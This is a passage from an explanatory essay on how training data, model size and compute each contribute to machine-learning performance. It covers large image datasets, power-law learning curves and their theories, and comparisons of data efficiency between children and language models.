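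Compute does not explain all of those 1.8 points. A network trained for 36 million steps on 100 million images would have processed each one about 12 times, and the repeats might have improved it less than new images did. Sun and colleagues did not report that experiment. They warned that their training settings were developed for a million images, and thought their results understated the effect of data at every dataset size.

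A larger dataset can look harmful if the network isn't trained for long enough. The network trained on 30 million JFT images for just under 4 million steps scored 31.9, below the ImageNet network's 34.5 on the same test photographs, even though the ImageNet network had a twenty-fifth as many images. The noisy labels may also have contributed. Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*, found the same effect with human-checked images. The usual training run on the ImageNet competition set processes about 100 million images, counting repeats. When they gave a network the same amount of training on the full ImageNet collection of 14 million, it did worse on the competition's test than a network trained on the competition set alone. It did much better when they trained it three or ten times as long. On JFT-300M, their network seemed to make no progress over eight weeks of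 processor time, but it clearly improved over eight months. A researcher with a small budget could easily have concluded that the extra data was useless.

Pretraining's contribution to the COCO scores is also in doubt, because longer training on COCO can sometimes replace it. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) trained object detectors on COCO's 118,000 images alone, starting from random parameters. With a normal amount of training, a 50-layer detector scored 36.8, compared with 40.3 for one pretrained on ImageNet. With three times as much training, it scored 41.3 and the pretrained detector scored 41.1. The longer training from scratch took about as much computation as pretraining and fine-tuning together. On this task, ImageNet's million extra photographs shortened training on COCO but did not improve the final score. He and colleagues did not repeat the test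 with JFT-300M, so its images may have added something that longer training could not.

### Instagram hashtags

Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018), also at Facebook, trained networks on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram images in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*. They chose hashtags that matched nouns in WordNet, merged synonyms such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos, and trained the networks to predict each image's hashtags. Training one network with 193 million parameters took 22 days on 336 graphics cards.

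"Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining" (2018) reported a best ImageNet accuracy of 85.4%, compared with 79.8% without Instagram pretraining. The best result came from the largest network, with 829 million parameters, pretrained on 940 million images rather than the full 3.5 billion. When networks were trained on ImageNet alone, going beyond 193 million parameters brought no meaningful improvement, but after pretraining on the 940 million Instagram images, accuracy rose from 84.2% with 193 million parameters to 85.4% with 829 million.

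The learning curves ran from 3.5 million to 3.5 billion images. They were again close to log-linear and were steeper for larger networks. They began to flatten between one billion and 3.5 billion images, even on harder tests where accuracy was far below 100%.

These curves separate data from compute better than Google's did. Mahajan and colleagues set the length of training by choosing two extremes and interpolating between them. One example they give is 120 epochs on 1.2 million images and 2 epochs on 3.5 billion. Between those two, the number of distinct images grows about 2,900-fold, while the number processed grows from 144 million to 7 billion, or about 49-fold. For the plotted curves, the extremes were 300 million images processed at the small end and 7 billion at the large end. Interpolating in a straight line gives these schedules:

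| Distinct images | Images processed | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 300 million | 86 |
| 35 million | 360 million | 10 |
| 350 million | 964 million | 2.8 |
| 3.5 billion | 7 billion | 2 |

When the data grows tenfold, from 3.5 million to 35 million images, compute grows by only a fifth, so nearly all of the improvement comes from having more distinct images. The curve bends between 350 million and 3.5 billion images, where compute grows fastest, by about sevenfold, so too few training steps is not an obvious explanation. Mahajan and colleagues thought their networks were too small to make full use of so many images.

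They also found that bad labels did surprisingly little damage. Replacing 10% of the hashtags with random ones lowered accuracy by less than one point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about two. The choice of hashtags mattered more than the experiment on JFT categories had suggested. On the standard ImageNet test, networks trained with about 1,500 hashtags chosen to match its categories did better than networks trained on twice as many images with 17,000 hashtags. On a test with 9,000 categories, the networks trained with 17,000 hashtags did better by about 7 points. The best training data depended on the task. For locating people's joints, training on a billion Instagram images gave worse results than training on ImageNet (65.3 against 67.0).

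### Three billion images

Google's later dataset, JFT-3B, has nearly three billion images, labeled by a partly automatic process using about 30,000 labels. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) used it to train a network with nearly two billion parameters that reached 90.45% accuracy on ImageNet. Unlike Sun and colleagues, they varied the number of images and the length of training separately. They also fitted power laws to their results.

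The results below are for a network with about 300 million parameters, pretrained on 4,096 images per step. After pretraining, the team trained a simple classifier on ten labelled photographs from each ImageNet category and measured its accuracy on new photographs.

| Training steps | Images processed | 30 million distinct images | 300 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.12 billion | 57.4% | 57.4% | 57.7% |
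| 400,000 | 1.6 billion | 72.2% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| 4,000,000 | 16 billion | 67.2% | 78.7% | 81.5% |

At 30,000 steps, the network has made four passes through 30 million images, as in Sun and colleagues' 2017 experiment. Having ten or a hundred times as many images would have made almost no difference at that point. Training on 300 million images for a similar number of passes takes roughly 300,000 to 400,000 steps and gives an accuracy of up to 77%. A curve drawn as in the 2017 experiment would show a gain of nearly 20 points that seems to come from the additional data. But training for 400,000 steps on the original 30 million images gains about 15 of those points, and the tenfold increase in data adds the other 5.

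Data matters more as training gets longer. By 4 million steps, the network trained on 30 million images had processed each one more than 500 times, and its accuracy had fallen 5 points below its earlier peak. At that stage, its accuracy was 11.5 points lower than with 300 million images. The benefit of more data also depends on the size of the network. With 5.5 million parameters and 4 million steps, a hundredfold increase in images improved accuracy only from 51.6% to 52.1%, which supports the suspicion that AlexNet was too small for the Flickr dataset.

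Zhai and colleagues found that JFT-3B gave better results than JFT-300M even before a network had completed one pass through the smaller collection. At that point no image had repeated in either case, so both networks had trained on the same number of distinct images. Size therefore can't explain all of JFT-3B's benefit, and its images or labels must have been better or more suitable for the tests.

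### Private collections and replication

Google did not release JFT-300M or the network that Sun and colleagues trained on it, so outsiders could not repeat the 2017 experiment or run the missing comparison at equal numbers of training steps. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledged that nobody else could replicate their work either. Other groups could view public Instagram photographs by hashtag, but they could not download them in bulk or find out exactly which ones Facebook had used.

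Researchers elsewhere had to build substitutes for JFT-300M. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Tencent ML-Images*, combined two public collections into one of 17.6 million images and trained a 101-layer network on it for 60 epochs. Counting repeats, the network processed about 1.1 billion images, nearly as many as in Sun and colleagues' run, with a seventeenth of the distinct images. Wu and colleagues report better results after fine-tuning than those for JFT-300M. Their collection had an advantage on ImageNet tests, since more than ten million of its images came from ImageNet, and they also used a different loss function. Still, the comparison suggests that a far smaller public collection could provide much of JFT-300M's benefit.

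Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *How to train your ViT?*, came to a similar conclusion from inside Google. They trained networks on the full public ImageNet collection for longer than usual and with heavily altered copies of the photographs. These networks matched or beat earlier ones of the same design trained on JFT-300M, which has about 25 times as many images. They estimate that well-chosen alterations and other safeguards against memorisation help about as much as a tenfold increase in data, but reaching the same accuracy takes about as much compute either way. To isolate the effect of data, they also compared 300 epochs on 1.3 million public photographs with 30 epochs on 13 million. The larger set gave clearly better results across a group of 19 other tasks, but the difference was less clear on ImageNet, so the most widely quoted test was a poor one for detecting the benefit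 of more images.

*Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (Singh, Gustafson and colleagues, 2022) came from Facebook's parent company, Meta, which released networks trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images so others could test them without having the photographs. The paper's comparison with Google's best networks has gaps where both the network and its training images were private. It also includes a network trained only on the 1.28 million competition photographs, with a reported accuracy of 85.5%, slightly above the 85.4% reached in 2018 by a network trained using 940 million Instagram images. The newer network used larger versions of the photographs and newer training methods. A larger network of the same family reached 88.4% with a different method, in which another network labeled images from JFT-300M.

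## Power laws in vision, speech and language, 2017 to 2019

Google's and Facebook's experiments with hundreds of millions of photographs covered only computer vision, and most of their curves came from networks of a fixed size trained on increasing amounts of data. In 2017 Hestness and colleagues at Baidu measured learning curves for translation, text prediction, image recognition and speech recognition, and looked for the best network size for each amount of training data. The work took about 50 years of GPU time, spread over many GPUs.

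### The Baidu experiments

For each task, the team shuffled a large training set and took subsets of increasing size. They trained networks of many sizes on the smallest subset and kept the one that did best on held-out examples. They used its size to guess how large a network the next subset would need, trained several candidates near that size, and repeated this up to the largest subset. Each point on the curve is therefore the best result they could get from a given amount of data.

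In every task, error fell as a power law over the middle of the range. The last two columns below follow from the exponents, assuming the curve has no floor.

| Task | What the curve measures | Exponent | Reduction when data doubles | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | Loss | −0.0656 | 4% | 39,000 times |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | −0.094 | 6% | 1,600 times |
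| Translation, German to English | Wrong tokens | −0.128 | 8% | 225 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
| ImageNet, first guess | Wrong labels | −0.309 | 19% | 9 times |
| ImageNet, best of five guesses | Wrong labels | −0.488 | 29% | 4 times |

Some of the difference between tasks comes from how they are scored. The last two rows describe the same networks and photographs, but the error falls much faster when only one of five guesses has to be right.

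The figure of 39,000 for word prediction also depends heavily on the missing floor. Nobody can always guess the next word of a text, so some loss will remain however much text a model is trained on. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that leaving out the floor can easily make an exponent look less than half its true size. Suppose the loss is 4, the floor is 2, and the part above the floor shrinks with an exponent of −0.15. Ten times the data reduces the loss to 3.42, and fitting a power law with no floor to these two losses gives an exponent of −0.07. By that fit, an enormous training set would halve the loss to 2, but no finite training set can reach the floor.

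More data also meant more compute in these experiments. The number of parameters in the best word-prediction network grew roughly as the 0.69 power of the training set size, so ten times the text required about 5 times the parameters and, for the same number of epochs, about 49 times the compute. On the same assumptions, the 39,000-fold increase in text would require about 57 million times the compute. The Baidu curves therefore show the effect of more data when compute is not the bottleneck, rather than the effect of data alone.

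### Three regions of the curve

Hestness and colleagues divide a typical learning curve into small-data, power-law and irreducible-error regions. Their ImageNet networks stayed in the small-data region, where a model can only guess, until they had about 25 photographs per category. With 1,000 categories, guessing gives an error of 99.9%, so a researcher with 20 photographs per category could have concluded that neural networks do not work. The team reached the irreducible-error region only on toy problems, so they did not directly measure the irreducible error on real tasks.

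The power-law region was not always as straight as the published lines suggest. Results on the largest pieces of the training data tended to drift above the line, which the team attributed to poorly chosen training settings. More tuning brought the word models' results back to the line or just above it. The tuning was sensible, but it means the straight line was partly a target that the researchers worked towards.

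### Telling a power law from a log-linear curve

A power law with a small exponent looks log-linear over a short range because m^b equals e^(b × ln m), which is close to 1 + b × ln m when b × ln m is small. For example, Sun and colleagues' log-linear object-detection scores rose from 31.9 with 30 million images to 36.8 with 300 million. At 95 million images, the midpoint on a logarithmic axis, a log-linear curve through both scores gives 34.35, and a power law for the shortfall from a perfect score gives 34.40.

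The two descriptions give clearly different predictions when the slope is steep and the range is long. *Deep Speech 2* (2015), which describes an earlier speech recogniser trained partly on Baidu's own recordings, provides an example. The recogniser's developers trained one network of 68 million parameters on random samples of up to 12,000 hours of transcribed English. The table compares the share of words the network got wrong with two predictions, each based only on the results for 120 and 1,200 hours.

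| Hours of speech | Measured error | Log-linear prediction | Power-law prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | | |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | | |
| 2,400 | 11.7% | 9.2% | 11.0% |
| 6,000 | 9.5% | 3.0% | 8.2% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | −1.6% | 6.5% |

The log-linear prediction ends below zero, which is impossible. The power law is much more accurate but still predicts too much improvement. *Deep Speech 2* reports a reduction of about 40% for each tenfold increase in data, which is closer to the reduction from the second tenfold increase (39%) than from the first (53%).

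One likely reason for the slowdown is that the network stayed the same size. In a separate test on the full dataset, enlarging a similar network from 18 million to 100 million parameters lowered the error from 10.6% to 7.8%. The developers also suspected that the variety of speakers, microphones and background noises mattered as much as the number of hours, but their recordings lacked the labels needed to check.

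### Why small models stop gaining from data

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, fitted one formula to the effects of data and model size together. With m training examples and p parameters, its core is:

error = a × m^(−α) + b × p^(−β) + c

The first term shrinks with more data and the second with a larger model, while c is the minimum that remains however much both grow. The full version adds a correction for very small models and datasets, where predictions are no better than chance.

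Suppose the data term is 16 percentage points, the size term is 8, both exponents are 0.5 and c is zero. The error starts at 24%. Four times the data reduces it to 16%, sixteen times to 12% and 64 times to 10%, but it can never fall below 8%. A network with four times the parameters has a size term of 4 points, so 64 times the data reduces its error from 20% to 6%. Hestness and colleagues saw the same pattern in translation, where networks of 17 million and 48 million parameters each approached their own minimum error. The longer power law in their table appeared only when they moved to a bigger network as the data grew.

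Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the formula on six image datasets and three text datasets, with more than 40 combinations of model and data size for each. They then tried to predict the error of large training runs from small ones. For ImageNet, the small runs used at most a sixteenth of the full network's parameters and at most an eighth of the images. The predictions for larger runs differed from the measured error by 4.5% of its value on average. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the average difference was 0.5%.

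The formula also gives a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data. If training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples, error is lowest for a given amount of compute when α times the data term equals β times the size term. Later scaling laws for compute rely on the same trade-off.

In the example above, the 64-fold increase in data removes 14 points from the error of either network. If real networks behaved this way, dividing the credit between data and model size would be easy, because the order of the two improvements would not matter. But other formulas also describe the measurements well. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, a study of machine translation, used:

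loss = a × (1/m + C)^p

Here p is an exponent, about 0.25 in their results, and C is a constant that gets smaller as the model grows. If C is negligible, ten times the data cuts the loss by 44%. If C starts out equal to 1/m, the same increase cuts the loss by only 14%, so the benefit of more data depends on model size. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the formula with separate terms often fits noticeably worse than other methods. The clean separation between the effects of data and model size may therefore come from the choice of formula.

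### Does a better architecture change the slope?

Hestness and colleagues found that changes in network design moved the curve up or down but barely changed its slope. For word prediction, they compared two kinds of recurrent network, which read a text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. The two kinds had almost the same slope, and so did two quite different speech recognisers. For character prediction, Adam, a newer rule for adjusting the parameters, lowered the loss by about 5% at every training set size.

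If this held generally, each improvement in algorithms would lower the loss as much as multiplying the data by a fixed factor. Given the exponent for characters, a 5% lower loss is equivalent to training on about 1.7 times as much text. However, the networks trained with Adam needed 8 to 11 times as many parameters to achieve this saving in data.

A fixed slope supports the data account in one way, because a single good idea would improve results once, while further progress along the curve would need more and more data. But good ideas are also very valuable where the slope is shallow. In word prediction, an architecture that lowers the loss by 10% has the same effect as using 5 times as much text, which may be harder to find than the architecture. In a task with the ImageNet exponent, the same improvement is equivalent to only 1.4 times the data.

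Bansal and colleagues found evidence for the fixed slope using up to 512 million English-German sentence pairs. They compared two transformers with a hybrid of a transformer and a recurrent network, each with about 300 million parameters, and one exponent fitted all three. Filtering the sentences or adding random errors to them also made little difference to the slope, but replacing human translations with machine-made ones made it considerably shallower.

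Other comparisons have found different slopes. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) compared ten designs at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The standard transformer improved fastest with scale, although it was not always the best at a given amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that Baidu had used. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Most changes to the transformer since 2017 did not give an advantage that grew with scale. The models in this study had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the gap at the scale of current chatbots is an extrapolation.

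Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, improved the transformer's slope by adding layers partway through training. Together with a small change to how signals pass between blocks of layers, this gave a compute multiplier of 1.30 at 10^18 FLOP and 1.55 at 10^20. The researchers suggest that others may have missed such effects by training modified networks with settings that suited the standard one. When they did this themselves, the modified network's advantage in slope disappeared.

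These three studies mostly measure performance against compute or model size, so they do not directly contradict Baidu's result about data. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) also measured the slope for data in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, and their findings do challenge Baidu's result. Their networks predict the forces on a molecule's atoms. When the molecule rotates, the forces rotate with it, and this symmetry can be built into the network or learned from up to 34 million examples. Networks with more of the symmetry built in had steeper curves for data, model size and compute.

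This is a counterexample to the view that enough data makes built-in knowledge unnecessary. It comes from physics, where the rule is exact, and designers of language models have no comparably exact rule to build in. The Baidu result still seems to describe most small changes to a network well, but it is too strong as a law. Hestness and colleagues compared few designs, mainly recurrent ones, and did not test the transformer, which appeared the same year.

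### What sets the slope

One family of theories derives the exponent from the dimension of the data, meaning the number of independent ways examples can vary. A learner can answer a new case well if it has seen a similar one, so its error depends on the distance to the nearest training example. On a line, doubling the number of examples halves the typical distance. Halving the distance takes four times as many examples on a surface and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. If error is proportional to distance, the exponent is −1/d. The 1990s theory in which a learner had to find a cut-off point on a scale is the case d = 1, with an exponent of −1.

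A photograph has millions of pixel values, but the photographs people take vary in far fewer ways, which makes it possible to learn from them. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) points out that the theory explains why measured exponents are often so small, and why they seem not to depend on network size once the network is large enough. Experiments in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) also support the theory. Switching to another dataset or adding noise changed the exponent a lot, while merging the categories into broader ones did not.

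Taken literally, however, the rule gives about 15 dimensions for word prediction and 3 for ImageNet, and photographs surely vary in more than three ways. If error falls with the square of the distance, the estimates double. The theory does not specify the power, so it is hard to refute with a measured exponent alone.

The other leading theory is based on the long tail of rare patterns. Suppose the k-th most common pattern has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+s). After D examples, the learner has seen most patterns more frequent than 1/D, which are roughly the first D^(1/(1+s)). The remaining patterns make up a share of the data proportional to D^(−s/(1+s)), which is also the learner's error if it fails on exactly those patterns. The exponent is −0.5 when s = 1 and −0.065 when s = 0.07, and the second value is almost the same as Baidu's figure for words. Word frequencies in a language follow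 a similar rule, with s close to zero. The match is suggestive, but the Baidu exponent may be too small because the fit leaves out the error floor.

Barkeshli and colleagues showed that a power law can arise without a long tail. They trained small transformers to predict the next step of a random walk among about 8,000 points, where no point or link was much more common than the rest. The loss still fell as a power law, with an average exponent of about −0.75 for data. A learner has to estimate the probability of each step from a limited sample, and the error in those estimates shrinks gradually as the sample grows, even when nothing is rare.

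Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent from how quickly the connection between two words in a text weakens with distance and how much each extra word of context helps in guessing the next one. In a small sample, chance coincidences hide the weak connections between distant words, and more text makes them visible. In a collection of simple children's stories, ten times the text lets a model use context about 3.7 times as far back.

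Combining the two properties gave a predicted exponent of −0.185 for the stories and −0.141 for Wikipedia articles, and the learning curves of several transformers agreed with both. The team had to estimate the second property from the losses of trained models, because counting all possible contexts is infeasible, so the prediction partly depends on neural networks. The tests were also limited to contexts of a few dozen tokens.

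Liu and Gore (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They argue that the exponent for language models settles near −1/3 for almost any text because of the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. As predictions become more confident, the signal for improving them fades at a fixed rate, so the choice of data moves the curve without changing its slope. They suggest that exponents like those of Cagnetta and colleagues describe an earlier stage of training.

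Liu and Gore's argument affects how credit is divided because they tie the exponent to the number of training steps. Large language models usually see most of their text only once, so steps and data grow together, and improvement that seems to come from more text may come from longer training. They propose that, once a dataset is large and varied enough, developers could keep improving a model by reusing the data. The experiments with repeated tokens and photographs suggest that this works for only a few epochs.

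Researchers have not yet settled on a theory of scaling laws. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, notes that rigorous work on these laws does not yet cover transformers.

### Curves that misbehave

All these theories assume that error falls smoothly. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) tested this assumption on 265 datasets, using many learning methods and closely spaced training set sizes. About 14% of the learning curves showed statistically significant departures from the usual pattern, almost twice the share previously estimated.

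Some curves had a peak, where error rose and then fell again. For one classic method, theorists have shown that the peak is highest when the number of examples equals the number of measurements in each example. Other curves dipped, with error falling at first, then rising and not recovering. A few improved suddenly after a long flat stretch.

Only 1.5% of the curves for decision trees misbehaved, compared with 28% for a simple neural network and 58% for one type of support vector machine. Rescaling the inputs rarely helped. The datasets were mostly small tables of the kind a bank or hospital might keep, so these rates do not carry over to large language models. Still, the results show that extending a curve from a few small training runs can be risky, particularly because deep learning researchers usually measure far fewer points.

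### Selecting data to beat the power law

Hestness and colleagues found nothing that made the slope steeper, and suggested looking at how developers select and filter data. The cut-off example shows why selection could help. With randomly chosen examples, narrowing the gap around the cut-off to a millionth of the scale takes about a million labels. Labeling the example in the middle of the remaining gap each time halves the gap, so 20 labels are enough. Error then falls exponentially, faster than any power law.

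According to Cagnetta and colleagues, Sorscher and colleagues (2022) showed in theory and in practice that data selection can produce better than power-law improvement. Ordinary filtering usually helps less. It left the slope unchanged in the translation experiments, and it gave a constant-factor benefit when Chen and colleagues switched from a general web collection to one filtered for educational value.

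Selection also requires a large pool of unlabelled data. The learner in the example uses only 20 examples, but it must have about a million to choose from so that it can find the middle of ever smaller gaps. Selection saves nearly all of the labelling and most of the training compute, but not the work of collecting the pool.

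## The need for so much data as a sign of missing understanding

A network needs thousands of times as much text to halve its loss in word prediction, according to Baidu's measurements. People seem to learn from far less, and some researchers argue that a system that needs thousands of examples where a person needs a few has not really understood what it is learning.

### An igloo, a schmister and a definition

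In the Atari game Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compared people at this game with DQN, a DeepMind network that learned 49 Atari games by trial and error from the screen and the score. A professional gamer practised each game for about two hours. DQN played each one for 924 hours, almost 500 times as long, and trained on each recorded frame about eight more times. It still scored less than 10% of the gamer's result on Frostbite. An improved version eventually reached 83% of the gamer's score, but it was at 46% after 231 hours and barely better than random play after two hours. Two of the researchers watched an expert play for two minutes and matched the gamer's score within 20 minutes of practice.

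Lake and colleagues think people manage this by building a model of the game. Even infants expect objects to persist and other people to have goals, so a new player quickly guesses what the figure on the screen is trying to do and what might kill it. The same model works for other goals, so someone who can play Frostbite can also try to get the lowest possible score or beat a friend by only a little. DQN would have to be retrained for each of these goals, and Lake and colleagues expected that merely recolouring the objects would ruin its play.

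Marcus (2018) wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning a concept from a definition, and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples. In his example, people who are told that the made-up word "schmister" means a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 know at once whether they have one. He also cited an experiment in which seven-month-old infants picked up an abstract, language-like rule in two minutes.

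In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, defines a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise to those tasks. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) expresses this roughly as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed for them. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same chess rating, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent by this definition. Chollet defines intelligence this way because developers can give a system almost any skill with enough data, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence.

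### From slow learning to missing understanding

Put in steps, the argument runs:

1. People reach a given level of skill with far fewer examples than a neural network.
2. They need so few because they understand the task, meaning that they know what the objects are, what causes what and what the goal is.
3. A network that needs far more examples therefore lacks this understanding, even once it performs as well as a person.

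Needing a lot of data doesn't show that a network lacks understanding, even if people learn faster because they understand. Suppose two networks each learn addition from a million sums, one by storing the answers and the other by finding the rule for carrying digits. Both learned slowly, but only the second can add numbers longer than any it has seen. Similarly, a mathematician who lost the ability to form new memories would acquire no new skills, but she would still understand the proofs she already knew.

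Slow learning is at most a reason to suspect that a system lacks understanding, because a system with a huge training set can do well on familiar cases without finding the general rule. Researchers have to change the task to tell whether it has learned the rule. Marcus's stronger evidence comes from tests that do this. A successor to DQN failed at the game Breakout when researchers changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. In another experiment, 16 language systems answered questions about passages, and their average accuracy fell from 75% to 36% when researchers added an irrelevant sentence to the passages. These failures would be equally strong evidence of missing understanding if the systems had learned quickly.

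Chollet avoids the faulty step because he defines intelligence so that inefficient learning is low intelligence. This leaves open whether his definition captures what people mean by the word. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, which use puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation, may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

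### Prior experience and evolution

An obvious objection to the Frostbite comparison is that the gamer had years of experience with objects, animals and probably other games, while DQN started each game from scratch. Lake and colleagues agree, and reply that this is their point, because people never start from scratch and machines that learn like people will need a similarly rich starting point. But this changes the claim. If prior knowledge explains the difference, DQN's 924 hours of training reflect what it lacked at the beginning and are little evidence of what a better-prepared network could learn in two hours.

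Other comparisons give the network some preparation. One network first learned 13 Atari games by imitating expert networks. It could then play a new game for one or two million frames and reach scores that had previously taken four or five million. This cut playing time from about 20 hours to between 5 and 9, but Lake and colleagues found informally that people needed only minutes.

They also report results on recognising a new handwritten character from a single example. People were wrong 4% of the time. The best networks were wrong 23% of the time after pretraining on five alphabets, and their error rate was still two to three times the human rate after pretraining on 30. A program that represents characters as sequences of pen strokes matched the human error rate after five alphabets. This supports the idea that knowing how something is produced reduces the need for examples, although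 the programmers supplied much of that knowledge.

Some defenders of deep learning count evolution as an enormous earlier round of training for humans. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the AlexNet paper who now runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed this idea with Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025). He found it plausible for vision, hearing and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. Good inherited vision may be one reason a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, and people learn them efficiently too. Sutskever concluded that people probably have a better learning method, rather than a large store of inherited knowledge.

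The size of the human genome supports the same conclusion. It has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes, while GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Evolution could have passed on a good way of learning and some useful expectations, but nothing like the contents of a pretrained language model.

### Children's words and models' tokens

Language allows a more direct comparison, because researchers have measured how much of it children hear. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure at 2 to 7 million words a year, and less than 100 million by the age of 13. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on more than 32 trillion, the latter at least 320,000 times the child's total. According to *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, a person learning language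 at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. That is how long it would take to hear GPT-3's training set at about 3.3 million words a year. At the same pace, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's would take nearly 10 million years.

In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz cite the data gap between children and language models as a reason to reject the claim that the models have refuted Chomsky's approach to language. They argue that the central mystery of language learning is how children become fluent with so little exposure, and that a model trained on vastly more text does not solve it.

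But the ratio exaggerates how much text a model needs to learn language itself. DeepSeek's model also learned programming, law, chemistry and many languages from those tokens, and no 13-year-old knows all that. A fairer test is to train a model on as many words as a child encounters and measure how much of a child's language it learns.

### Training on a child's share of text

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to training a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. More than half of the organisers' own collection for the first year was transcribed or scripted speech, including film subtitles and conversations with children.

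One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. The best model in 2023 scored about 3% below people, and the winning design had a higher overall score than Llama 2, a Meta model trained on trillions of words. Warstadt and colleagues think such results reflect real grammatical generalisation, since linguists use the same kind of sentence pairs to study people.

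The winner's training was not much like a child's experience, though. The model made more than 450 passes through the 100 million words, or 45 billion words counting repeats, and its smaller version made more than 2,000 passes through 10 million. Its developers had used computation to make up for a shortage of text. Entrants who used more compute also did better in the 2024 contest, so from 2025 the organisers capped training at a billion words counting repeats, which usually means ten passes through the data.

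In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report that no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the organisers' baseline, a retrained version of the 2024 winner. Some models matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the sentence pairs in BLiMP, but all fell short of people on a broader set of language tasks. Models trained on 100 million words were also well behind children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation. According to *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, even the most impressive early entries could not produce and understand basic questions, which children can do by the age of two.

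*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules of the latest BabyLM competition, which keeps the limits on words and exposure and adds a track for models trained on a mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese. The organisers still don't limit compute, partly because, by some estimates, the entries are unlikely to use more computation than a child's brain.

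By Moravec's figure of 100 trillion operations per second, the brain performs about 4 × 10^22 operations over 13 years. The organisers' main 2025 baseline has about 120 million parameters and processes 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats. Under the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, its training takes about 1.2 × 10^18 operations.

| Learner | Words or tokens processed | Operations | Operations per word or token |
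|---|---|---|---|
| Child up to 13 | 100 million | 4 × 10^22 | 4 × 10^14 |
| BabyLM baseline, 2025 | 1.6 billion | 1.2 × 10^18 | 7 × 10^8 |
| GPT-3 | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 | 1 × 10^12 |

By these numbers, the child uses about 400 times as much computation per word as GPT-3. The estimate is very rough, and most of a brain's activity is unrelated to language. Still, people may need less data partly because they use more computation on each example. Sutskever also raised the possibility that human neurons compute more than we think. If so, the human advantage in data is partly an advantage in compute, and comparing only word counts would overstate how much of it comes from a better way of learning.

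### What children see and hear

Words are also only part of a child's experience. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) lists three possible explanations for the gap: concepts children already have, the sights and sounds that accompany language, and the social, interactive nature of what they hear.

BabyLM's results so far give little support to the last two, sight and interaction. Entrants could train on captioned images, and in 2025 they could also let a larger model respond to what their own model wrote. None of the image entries beat the organisers' baselines, and none of the interactive entries beat the best text-only models, so the 2026 edition has no separate tracks for either. Captioned photographs capture little of a child's experience, and the contest's preprocessed images may have held the entrants back. But children born blind also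 learn to speak, so sight cannot be essential for learning grammar from few words.

Sight matters more directly for learning what words refer to. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, about as much as a toddler sees in five waking days. One part of the network turned video frames into lists of numbers, another did the same for the words spoken at the time, and training made the lists for matching frames and words more similar. The researchers then tested whether the network could match a word to one of four pictures. It did well on 22 categories from the child's own videos and modestly on 64 categories shown in unfamiliar pictures.

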